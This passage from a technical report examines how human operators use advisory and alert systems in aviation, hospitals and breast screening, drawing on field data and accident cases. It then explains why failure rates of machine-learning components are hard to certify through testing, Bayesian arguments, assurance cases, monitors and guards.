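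The radar data also showed a cause of missing advice that a calculation from component failures would leave out. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, TCAS was reported as not operating on 1.4%. Some of these flights were permitted, because the rules allow airlines to fly for several days with TCAS out of service. Another 0.6% spent at least five minutes at high altitude in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no instructions to climb or descend. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of those crews had selected the wrong mode.

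### Controllers and false conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers also work with alerts. A conflict alert warns that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow, and a minimum safe altitude warning indicates that an aircraft is dangerously low. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings from 22 US facilities, and used voice recordings to find out what the controllers did.

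| | Conflict alerts | Altitude warnings |
|---|---|---|
| No response, en route centres | 62% | 91% |
| No response, facilities near airports | 44% | 61% |
| Of the responses, share made before the alert | 67% | 68% |
| Estimated share that were nuisance or unnecessary | 81–87% | 87–97% |

The estimates in the last row match the combined share of alerts that got no response and alerts that came after the controller had already acted. For en route conflict alerts, this is 62% + 0.67 × 38%, or about 87%. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a later paper by the same researchers, put the nuisance rate for en route conflict alerts at 62%, which is the share that got no response. The difference in definition therefore changes the rate by 25 percentage points.

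Both estimates rely on the controllers' behaviour as evidence that an alert was unnecessary. If a controller wrongly ignored an alert and the aircraft happened to miss each other, the alert would count as a nuisance. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error (a breach of the required separation) or a lesser deviation. This is reassuring, but with only about 300 unanswered conflict alerts, the true rate of these events could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level.

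Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar data on 497 conflict alerts from five US facilities to test whether frequent false alerts make controllers slower to respond to real ones. They classed 47% of the alerts as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss real ones or respond late, and their aircraft did not lose separation more often. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

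This is good evidence that a high false-alert rate doesn't always make people ignore real alerts, although a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a small effect. The finding probably applies best to people who watch the hazard themselves. A controller can see a conflict develop on radar and uses the alert as a backup, whereas a pilot in cloud has no comparable view of a ridge.

The false-alert rate can be much higher. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts recorded in a West African control centre's airspace from January to November 2023. Experienced controllers judged only two valid. Another 229 involved only one aircraft. The system combined radar with positions broadcast by the aircraft, and when the two didn't match, it treated one aircraft as two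 at the same height with no distance between them. These are false alerts in the strict aviation sense because they came from a fault, and adjusting the threshold would not prevent them.

Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73% said they analysed these alerts before acknowledging them, and 27% said they simply inhibited them. No incident followed, perhaps because other alerts warned the controllers of conflicts earlier. But the records contain only two valid alerts in 11 months, which is too few to tell whether inhibiting the alerts was safe.

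British controllers also describe learning to sort alerts. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two UK operations rooms and held discussions with 12 controllers. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts shown by a tool were never conflicts, and that controllers had to learn to weed them out. Another said that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on". Both figures are impressions, and the two controllers may have had different tools or situations in mind. The discussions are more useful as evidence of how people learn an adviser's weaknesses. Controllers share tips with colleagues, and different shifts use the same tool in different ways, so an error rate measured for one team may not hold for another.

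### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, a US company that makes hospital record software, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. The first version became a well-known example of an advisory system that performed worse in service than Epic had reported.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 evaluation of Epic's sepsis model at the university's hospitals. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The gap was partly due to how Epic had defined success, because it had trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The researchers used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician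 had intervened.

The records covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The sepsis model gave alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. An alert could have helped most when a patient with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 such patients, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

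In another evaluation of the first version, covering 145,885 hospital stays, the results depended heavily on the time window. The model issued alerts in about 41% of the stays with sepsis, and about 31% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. But when the researchers counted only sepsis within six hours of an alert, the model found 14.7% of cases and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes, so many alerts came too late to be of much use.

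Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, but each hospital system trains the second on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, well above Michigan's 0.63. But the results varied widely between institutions. Staff still received many alerts, and most were false, so the positive predictive value was low despite the good AUC, as with the rare hazards in the earlier calculations.

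The figures also depend on whether researchers count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies score the model once per patient, for example by the highest risk it gave during the stay, although staff see a series of predictions. If a patient gets 100 low scores and one high score, a count by patient may record a success even if the high score came too late. The paper also reports that published AUCs for the model's first version ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

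These figures give good estimates of how often the model missed sepsis and how many unneeded alerts it gave, but they don't show what a nurse or doctor did after an alert, or whether patients fared better because of it.

### Two studies of people and advisers together

The MASAI trial in Sweden measured outcomes for more than 105,000 women who attended breast screening. For a randomly chosen half of the women, two radiologists read the mammograms as usual. For the others, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations with the highest score, and one radiologist read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. The final results appeared in 2026.

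| | With AI | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are found between screenings, and some of them are cancers that the earlier screening missed. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI-supported screening did not lead to an unacceptable increase in interval cancers. The radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without AI, some of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening or never found.

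MASAI is strong evidence about a whole screening procedure, but it can't be used to estimate the separate terms of an error budget. The AI changed both what the radiologists saw and how many of them read each mammogram. A cancer could also be missed because the AI gave it a low score, because a radiologist dismissed a correct mark, or because it was not visible.

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit and gives written advice with a green, yellow or red signal. Their 2025 study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

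These are relative reductions in errors that reviewers could find in the records, not in harm to patients. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. A clearer note could also make a visit look better to a reviewer. Penda had encouraged its staff to use the tool, so a clinic that merely installed it might see less benefit. Still, the study measured clinicians and the tool together on a realistic mix of patients, which the experiments with planted errors could not do.

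### The Royal Majesty and a position that looked valid

Accident investigations can show how one wrong output gets past several checks, which averages over thousands of cases can't. The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a well-documented example. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995, and less than an hour later its satellite positioning receiver lost its signal because the antenna cable had come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's compass and speed. This method can't correct for wind and current, so the error grew as the ship drifted. About 34 hours later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, some 17 miles off course.

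*On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) reconstructs what the crew could see and hear. The receiver's alarm sounded like a digital watch's and lasted less than a second. It came at a busy time, when the harbour pilot was leaving the ship. The receiver then showed the letters "DR", for dead reckoning, at about one-sixth the size of the position figures, which looked the same as before. The screen measured 7.5 by 9 centimetres and stood behind a curtain at the back of the bridge.

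The autopilot should have sounded an alarm if the satellite position differed from its own estimate. But the receiver labelled its estimated positions as valid satellite data, and the autopilot regularly used them to update its own estimate, so the two always agreed. A single loose cable therefore made both positions wrong, whereas an engineer drawing a fault tree might have shown them as two separate failures, joined by an AND gate, that must both occur to mislead the crew.

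The crew's repeated checks were not independent either. Each time the officers looked at the receiver, they were looking for a position to plot on a chart and found one, so they could miss the "DR" code for the same reason every time. If they had checked once an hour, with an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing the code each time, they would have had a 96% chance of noticing it within 30 hours.

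The accident mainly illustrates misleading output, because the autopilot and the main display presented an estimate as a valid position. The receiver is harder to classify because it did show that it had switched to dead reckoning, so an investigator could say that the officers misread a correct display. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) emphasised that the officers had missed repeated signs that the ship was off course. Lützhöft and Dekker object that information can be available without being easy to notice, and that the importance of these signs is obvious only in hindsight. The receiver's designer would count the accident towards h_r if they accepted the NTSB's emphasis, but towards m and h_w if they accepted the objection, in which case the remedy would be a different display.

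The officers had also learned from experience that the receiver was reliable. Earlier signal losses had lasted only a few minutes, and moving the antenna that February had mostly stopped them. None of the officers had worked with an integrated bridge system before this ship, and the owners had not bought the manufacturer's classroom and simulator training.

### Guam and an altitude warning that was switched off

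On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill while approaching Guam at night, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Part of the landing guidance was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, and they went below the minimum altitude for their position.

The radar system on Guam could give controllers a minimum safe altitude warning. But the FAA had disabled it within 54 nautical miles of the radar to reduce nuisance alerts, leaving it active only in a ring one mile wide. The NTSB calculated that had the warning not been disabled, it would have sounded about a minute before the crash, in time for the controller to alert the crew. The board named the crew's handling of the approach as the main cause and the disabled warning as a contributing factor.

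Inhibiting the warning cut unneeded alerts (f in the error budget) to almost zero, but raised the chance of a missed alert (m) to 100% across nearly the whole area. The motive is understandable, since Allendoerfer and colleagues later judged 87–97% of such warnings to be nuisance or unnecessary. Until the accident, the change would have looked like a success in any record that counted only nuisance alerts.

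Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend a less drastic remedy, which works like the snooze button on an alarm clock. A controller could silence an alert, but it would return if the situation met further criteria. They also suggest making alerts more prominent as the danger grows. Either change would keep some protection if an aircraft kept descending, but neither would reduce how often the system first detects a harmless approach.

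The accident shows why a limit on nuisance alerts should be paired with a limit on missed hazards. It can't show that inhibiting the warning was the wrong decision on average, because that would require knowing how many real alerts controllers elsewhere missed because of frequent nuisance alerts. Wickens and colleagues found no sign of such an effect for conflict alerts.

### "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

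The clearest example of misreading comes from TCAS. In older versions, the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but the wording left this out, and pilots had to find the required speed on an instrument. According to OPSGROUP's *TCAS Trouble*, an article for flight crews, many pilots increased their vertical speed instead. An aircraft climbing towards another would then reach the other's altitude sooner.

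Regulators had to decide whether pilots' wrong responses to TCAS were caused by the wording of its alerts or by the instruments. Boeing asked for the new version of TCAS to be optional while the industry looked for a better solution. EASA refused, because the wrong responses in European airspace had occurred with more than one type of aircraft and display, including the kind of display Boeing was then installing. In the new version, the pilot hears the action to take, "Level off, level off".

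The European radar data give some idea of how well the new wording works. Method B counts only one opposite response to 759 advisories to level off, which suggests that pilots now rarely misunderstand which way to go. Method A counts 315, or 42%, because many aircraft were still climbing or descending after 8 seconds. Method B is the better test of misreading here because it measures whether the pilot moved further in the wrong direction after the advisory.

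Even by Method B, 28% of the responses to these advisories were too weak. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots wait to level off until they reach the altitude the controller gave them. If so, many of these pilots understood the advisory but chose to delay. Nobody has published a count of responses to the old wording by the same method, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

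### What the records leave out

The table shows which terms of the error budget each record can help to estimate.

| Record | Adviser misses or misleads (m) | Unneeded alerts (f) | Failure after right output (h_r) | Failure after wrong output (h_w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European TCAS data | Only time out of use | No | Response, not harm | No |
| US conflict alerts | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Epic sepsis evaluations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
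| MASAI trial | Combined | Combined | Combined | Combined |
| Penda Health study | Combined | Combined | Combined | Combined |

The last column is the weakest because measuring h_w in service requires finding the cases where the adviser was wrong, and people often notice those only if harm follows. If the Royal Majesty's cable had been reconnected after an hour, the ship would probably have reached Boston, and no record would have shown that the crew had missed the alarm. Accident reports leave out the far more numerous occasions when a similar error did no harm, so researchers can't calculate a rate from them.

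Service records can also leave out hazards that everyone missed. If a hospital counts only the sepsis that its staff diagnosed, a patient whom both the staff and the model overlooked won't be recorded as a miss. The model's measured sensitivity will be too high, and its errors will seem to overlap with the staff's less than they do. The MASAI breast-screening trial reduced this problem by following women after screening to find cancers that appeared later, but this took years and more than 100,000 participants.

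Most records also don't show what would have happened without the adviser. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at how far apart aircraft passed in close encounters. When TCAS told a crew to descend, the average vertical gap was 407 feet if the crew complied, 295 feet if the response was too weak and 60 feet if the crew went the other way. These averages come from only 18 encounters, but they are in the expected order. But when TCAS told a crew to stop climbing, the average gap was 615 feet if the crew complied and 872 feet if it went the "opposite" way, probably because many of the crews in the "opposite" group levelled off late but still well before the aircraft passed each other. Measuring the benefit of TCAS would require knowing how close each pair would have come without it.

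Comparing incidents before and after an advisory system is introduced doesn't isolate the system's effect. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer, writes in allAfrica that reported incidents in South African general aviation rose by 77% in 2021–2022, while the country was adopting more automated control systems. She suggests that interactions between controllers, automation and regulations may help explain such increases. But the previous year was during the pandemic, when people presumably flew less, and the figures include no comparison group without the new systems.

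### Field results beside laboratory results

Pilots seem to follow TCAS less well in service than in experiments. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports that pilots fully complied in 68% of experimental runs, compared with 38% or 55% in the European radar data. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because compliance was measured over the whole advisory in the experiment but at a single moment in the radar study. Pilots in the experiment complied for 96.6% of an average advisory's duration, so the definition of compliance changes the result as much as the setting does. A training programme improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display had no significant effect.

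For an engineer, the more important comparison is with the values assumed in safety calculations. ICAO's tests of the TCAS logic assume a pilot who always responds correctly. The invented error budget allows people to fail after correct advice 0.2% of the time. By the more lenient method, crews in Europe did not respond or went the wrong way on about 10% of advisories. That rate is too high to leave out of a calculation, although most of those cases were harmless, so it is not an estimate of h_r.

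Field results on false alerts are more encouraging than experiments might suggest. The US controllers stayed responsive even though 47% of their conflict alerts were false. The other 53% were valid, which is well below the 70% reliability at which Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid stops being useful. The two results are compatible because controllers had their own view of the traffic and often acted first, so a poor alert took some of their attention but seldom replaced their judgement.

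The medical results can also be reconciled. In the British eye-tracking experiment, readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on cancers that the AI had missed, while in MASAI the group with AI had higher sensitivity overall. If an AI misses 10% of cancers, a 32-point fall on those lowers overall sensitivity by only about 3 points, and better performance on the other 90% can easily make up for it. Similarly, doctors in the Pakistan trial did worse when half of their cases came with planted errors, whereas Penda's clinicians saw only the errors the tool made naturally.

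A good average result in service doesn't show that people catch the adviser's mistakes, because the mistakes may just have been rare during the study. If a software update or a new group of patients made them more common, the average could worsen quickly, and only a separate measurement of h_w would have given warning.

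## Where established safety analysis fails for learned systems

An error budget requires a value for m, the chance that the adviser is wrong, and regulators want evidence for that value before the adviser enters service. Such evidence is hard to produce for learned components. A common explanation is that these components behave randomly. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) calls machine learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and conventional ones essentially deterministic.

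Training a neural network often starts from random numbers, but once a developer has trained it and fixed its parameters, running it is an ordinary calculation. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, note that such a model always gives the same output for the same input. If a model that reads mammograms misses a tumour in one image, it will miss it every time it gets that image.

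For a learned system, nobody has written down the correct output for every input. The rule in a terrain warning system sets the heights and speeds at which the alarm should sound, so an engineer can work out the right answer for any approach and trace a wrong one to a mistake in the code. Nobody has a comparable rule for telling a tumour from a harmless shadow. A neural network trained to do this makes errors that are scattered unpredictably across the possible images, and a small change to an image can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A correct answer on one image is therefore weak evidence that the network will be right on another, even if the two look alike to a radiologist.

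### What a failure probability means

A deterministic component can still have a failure probability, because chance decides which inputs it receives. Let wᵢ be the probability that the next demand is input i, and let eᵢ be 1 if the component gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

p = Σ wᵢeᵢ

The e values describe the component, and the w values, which engineers together call the operational profile, describe the place where people use it. Suppose a mammogram reader misses 5% of tumours in fatty breast tissue and 25% in dense tissue. It will miss 9% of tumours in a clinic where 20% of them are in dense tissue, and 17% in a clinic where 60% are. A single figure quoted for both clinics is incomplete because it leaves out the operational profile.

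The conversion from errors per demand to errors per hour also depends on how often demands occur. Delseny and colleagues consider a detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000. If a car meets one obstacle a minute in the city and one an hour in the countryside, the detector misses 0.06 obstacles per hour in the city and 0.001 per hour in the countryside.

### Requirements, tracing and code coverage

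Developers of conventional aviation software trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests of that code. They can then show that the program does everything it should and contains nothing extra. This method assumes that someone can write complete requirements.

Delseny and colleagues show how hard it is to specify a system that must detect pedestrians. One dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Changing the word to "person" includes them, but then "person" needs a definition. In practice, the training images and their labels supply that definition, so Delseny and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the specification.

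Mistakes in the labels become mistakes in the specification, and a test that uses similar labels won't find them. For example, Epic's first sepsis model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. It could have met that specification perfectly and still missed every patient the clinicians missed.

Good requirements would not be enough, because engineers can't trace them to the model's parameters. A model may have millions of parameters, and Durand and colleagues point out that nobody can follow the effect of a single one on the output. They suggest instead recording which images and labels went into each version. These records help an investigator work out how a faulty version arose, but they can't be used to predict what that version will do with a new image.

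Code coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests exercise, has no value for neural networks. Their code consists mostly of multiplications and additions that run for every input, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and coverage doesn't measure whether those are right.

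Some learned components avoid the worst of these problems because a conventional method already gives the right answer. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Its developers can presumably check the network's recommendation for any test flight by running the old algorithm. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has agreed on a way for the company to show compliance at level D, the level for minor failures. Mammogram software has no such reference, so its developers have to rely on biopsies and radiologists' judgement.

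### Rigour in place of a failure rate

Even for conventional software, evidence linking rigorous development to reliability is limited. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much a development method's past success should reassure a buyer. If the buyer starts with no opinion and the method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance is 11 ÷ 12, or about 92%, which leaves considerable doubt about a system that must almost never fail.

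Littlewood and Strigini later argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that good development practice is evidence that a program may contain no mistakes at all, but not direct evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. Rigorous development therefore has some value as evidence for a short conventional program, which may well be free of mistakes. But any useful image reader gets some images wrong, and its designer needs to know how many, which a well-documented training process doesn't establish.

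Regulators disagree about how much to rely on the development process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the planned industry standard for machine learning emphasises development over evaluation of the finished model. The committee writing the standard planned to cover only levels C and D in the first release because it had not agreed on guidance for the two strictest levels.

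### Fault trees and hidden failures

Fault trees for hardware usually assume that parts fail independently and at a constant rate, but a learned component's error rate changes with the conditions. If an aircraft's camera system errs mainly in fog, its errors cluster on foggy days, and an average hourly rate is too low for foggy flights and too high for clear ones. An engineer can partly solve this by giving each kind of weather its own branch of the tree, with its own failure probability per demand.

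A second learned component may fail in the same conditions as the first, such as fog. Delseny and colleagues list ways to make two components differ, such as training them on different data or giving them different sensors, but they say that estimating how far such differences prevent shared errors is an open challenge. Designers also can't easily add a conventional backup, because they tend to choose machine learning for tasks that conventional methods do less well.

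Regular checks don't help much with learned systems. They can find a hidden fault in a terrain warning computer, such as a broken circuit, but a detector that can't recognise a certain kind of tumour has no such fault, so it will pass every self-test and go on missing those tumours.

### False alert or nuisance alert

Suppose a learned detector marks a harmless shadow as a tumour. Every part is working and the parameters are those the regulator approved, so the mark looks like a nuisance alert. But nobody intended the detector to mark shadows, so the mark also resembles a false alert, which comes from a fault.

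Whether an unneeded alert is classed as false or as a nuisance matters when only false alerts have a numerical limit, as with terrain warnings. If a manufacturer could class all of a learned detector's unneeded alerts as nuisances, the limit would not apply to any of them. It is safer to count every alert that occurs without a hazard, as the term f in the error budget does, and to record the cause separately for engineers.

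### A changing world and a changing product

A test result holds only for the conditions the test sampled. Kläs and colleagues show how to allow for this, using the example of a component that detects stop signs in camera images from German roads. They want 99.99% confidence that the component misses no more than 2 signs in 1,000 without giving a warning. In a test on 100,000 representative images of stop signs, it may therefore miss at most 148 without a warning.

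However, the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the operational design domain, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. If b is the upper bound from testing and q is the share of demands outside the domain, then

failure probability ≤ b(1 − q) + q

If q is 5 in 10,000, the bound from testing has to fall from 2 in 1,000 to about 1.5 in 1,000, which allows at most about 105 misses instead of 148. More testing cannot bring the total below q. The calculation is also only as reliable as the estimate of q, which is partly an expert's guess about the future.

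Retraining can alter every parameter in a network, so the new version may miss tumours that the old one found. When a programmer corrects one rule in a conventional warning system, engineers can often work out which functions the change affects and retest those. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even in conventional software a bad correction can do unlimited harm to reliability, and that the only way to gain confidence in a correction seems to be a long run without failures.

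Epic's second sepsis model learns from each hospital system's own patients, so testing it at one hospital system does not test the version used at another, even if the result is good. A network also needs checking when it moves to new equipment, even if its parameters stay the same. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that developers train models on powerful computers and then run them on limited aircraft hardware, which can introduce small differences in behaviour.

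### Advisers that write text

Unlike a fixed image reader, a language model usually produces its output with some randomness. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software typically draws one at random using those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on another. In the formula for p, each e becomes a number between 0 and 1, the probability of a wrong answer to the corresponding question.

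Two advisers with the same p can behave differently. One might always be wrong on a tenth of questions, while the other might be wrong a tenth of the time on every question. Asking again would often expose the second adviser's errors but never the first's. A developer can make the output repeatable, but not necessarily correct, by always choosing the most probable fragment.

Variation in wording also makes testing harder. A terrain warning system receives a few measurements, but a nurse can describe the same patient in many ways, and a model may respond differently to each. The operational profile would have to include how often each phrasing occurs. The model's answers vary in wording too, so someone has to judge whether each one is right rather than compare it with a stored correct answer.

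The ways a written answer can be wrong are also harder to list. Engineers often search for hazards by applying guidewords such as "late", "wrong" and "absent" to each output and asking what would happen. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that AI may require new phrases such as "is a lie", "is biased" and "is offensive". A longer list helps, but each failure in a fault tree needs a severity, and "wrong advice" could cover both a misspelt drug name and a fatal dose.

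### How much testing can show

Because the other evidence is weak, testing has to carry more of the argument for a learned component. The basic calculation is short. If a component fails on each demand with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

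(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To support a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, a tester needs about 30,000 demands with no failures. If any failures occur, the tester needs more demands.

| Limit to support | Demands with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 150 | 240 | 310 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
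| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million |

The first row is the approximate limit for the adviser in the invented error budget, and many developers could afford that test.

However, a component that only just meets the limit will almost always fail the test. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 demands and the test requires 30,000 demands without a failure, a component with a true failure probability of 1 in 20,000 has only a 22% chance of passing. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to pass the first time should therefore aim for a failure probability of at most a tenth of the limit.

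Passing a test is weaker evidence of reliability when the developer has tested several versions. Suppose a developer tests ten versions, each on a fresh set of 30,000 demands, and each version fails on average once in 10,000 demands. The chance that at least one version passes without a failure is about 40%. If the developer reuses the same demands, later versions may fit those demands better without being more reliable. Durand and colleagues recommend that a separate team keep a test set that the developers never see.

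Demands are hard to collect when the hazard is rare. In breast screening, collecting 30,000 cancers would require screening more than 3 million women. Developers can instead collect known cancers or simulate demands, but they must then show that these resemble the demands that occur in service.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a valid test requires that the tester draw demands at random from an accurate operational profile, reproduce the real environment, and judge every result correctly, and that the future resemble the past. If image labelers are wrong once in 1,000, the test can't support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, because label errors will outnumber the system errors it is meant to detect. Similarly, 30,000 images from 300 patients are not 30,000 independent demands. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible,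 which shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the means of judging the results.

Learning theory can also bound a model's error on new data, using its error on the training data, the number of training examples and a measure of the model's complexity. Delseny and colleagues calculate that a typical large network would need about 10¹⁵ examples to keep the bound within 1 in 100,000 of its training error. Researchers have found tighter bounds for some cases, but a direct test still needs far fewer examples.

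### The strictest limits and the Bayesian reply

Butler and Finelli's calculation of more than a million years of testing applies to a control system that receives ten inputs a second. Testing takes less time when inputs are rare and tests are fast. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure in testing is 1.3 years, with the same limit on failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. Butler and Finelli set such slow systems aside because they were writing about real-time control, but many AI advisers also receive inputs infrequently.

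But someone has to decide whether each output was right, and those 1.3 years contain about 417 million tests. If a computer can check the answers, as it might for a recommended altitude, the test is conceivable. An expert who needed a minute for each answer would take nearly 800 years of unbroken work.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by another route. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's prior belief with new evidence. For an observer who starts with no relevant belief, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

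t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is 50%, and the chance that it will run another 10,000 is only 9%. Showing that it has an even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion-hour test without failure. Finding and fixing mistakes brought diminishing returns. In one program, the total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

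A reply to this argument starts from a stronger prior belief. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that reviewers who have examined a conventional program's design may be, say, 95% confident that it has no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that confidence with test results and assumes the worst about the remaining 5%. If the program runs for n hours without failing, the reviewers can expect it to run for about another 10n hours without failing.

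A manufacturer can extend its reliability claim in stages. It might need confidence in the first 100,000 hours of service, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. If the first year passes without failure, that experience supports a claim about the second, when more copies are in use. The safety researcher Koopman objects to this approach when it relies only on tests and experience, but accepts it when the prior confidence is justified. Early users still bear more risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider ethical as long as the early risk is acceptable.

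Most of the reassurance comes from the prior belief. With 95% initial confidence that the program is free of faults, the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours is at most about 3.6%, whatever a faulty program's failure rate. With 50% initial confidence, it could be as high as 40%. A learned image reader has practically no chance of being free of errors, so the method provides almost no assurance about it. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves consider it infeasible to understand AI components well enough to justify this kind of confidence.

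These results rule out proving the strictest limits by testing, but less demanding limits may still be measurable. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, which they had never proposed. The limit a tester can support depends on the system and the evidence available. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who merely follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. An adviser with a limit of 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000 is a good candidate for this kind of measurement.

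### Operational profiles and assurance cases

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a way to estimate the probability that a classifier will get a random input wrong. They combine the operational profile with evidence of robustness, here meaning how often the classifier is wrong on inputs close to ones with known answers. This also gives a designer some information about inputs that fall between the test images. They demonstrated the method on standard datasets and on underwater and ground robots.

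The estimate depends on the profile, which is hardest to establish for rare conditions because few examples exist. Small variations of a known image also don't cover everything that can change in service. A mammogram from a new make of scanner may differ from every training image in a way that no small adjustment reproduces.

An assurance case puts such estimates into a larger argument by breaking a claim, such as "the adviser misses no more than 1 tumour in 50", into smaller claims and attaching evidence to each. Kläs and colleagues propose two lines of argument, one that the component meets its numerical target and another that the developer has reduced the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The second matters for advisers with loose targets, because a developer who meets a limit of 1 in 50 might otherwise leave in errors that would be easy to remove.

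An assurance case makes it easier to find the weak points in an argument. In the stop-sign example, a reviewer can see that the result depends on an estimate of how often cars will leave the intended conditions, and can ask for better data. But laying out the argument doesn't make the estimate more accurate, and a reviewer may overlook an assumption that nobody wrote down.

### Monitors and guards

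Another approach is to catch errors while the system is running. Some monitors measure how far an input differs from the training data. Others record which parts of the network respond during training and warn when an unfamiliar pattern appears. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues don't count a miss as a safety-related failure of the component if it came with a warning that the output might be wrong.

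For an adviser, that warning goes to a person, so it has the same base-rate problem as any other alert. If an adviser is wrong on 20 of 1,000 outputs, a monitor that flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones misses 4 errors, but about three quarters of its warnings are false alarms. Delseny and colleagues add that such monitors were still a research topic when they wrote, with no guarantee of reliability. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs will also miss confident errors on familiar-looking images.

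Bloomfield and Rushby put less trust in the learned component and more in what surrounds it. They recommend checking its behaviour with guards, which are simpler systems that engineers assure by conventional means where possible. If an AI system advises on drug doses, a guard could compare each recommendation with a table of maximum doses. This would stop the most dangerous overdoses however badly the AI performed, but it would let through a wrong dose within the permitted range.

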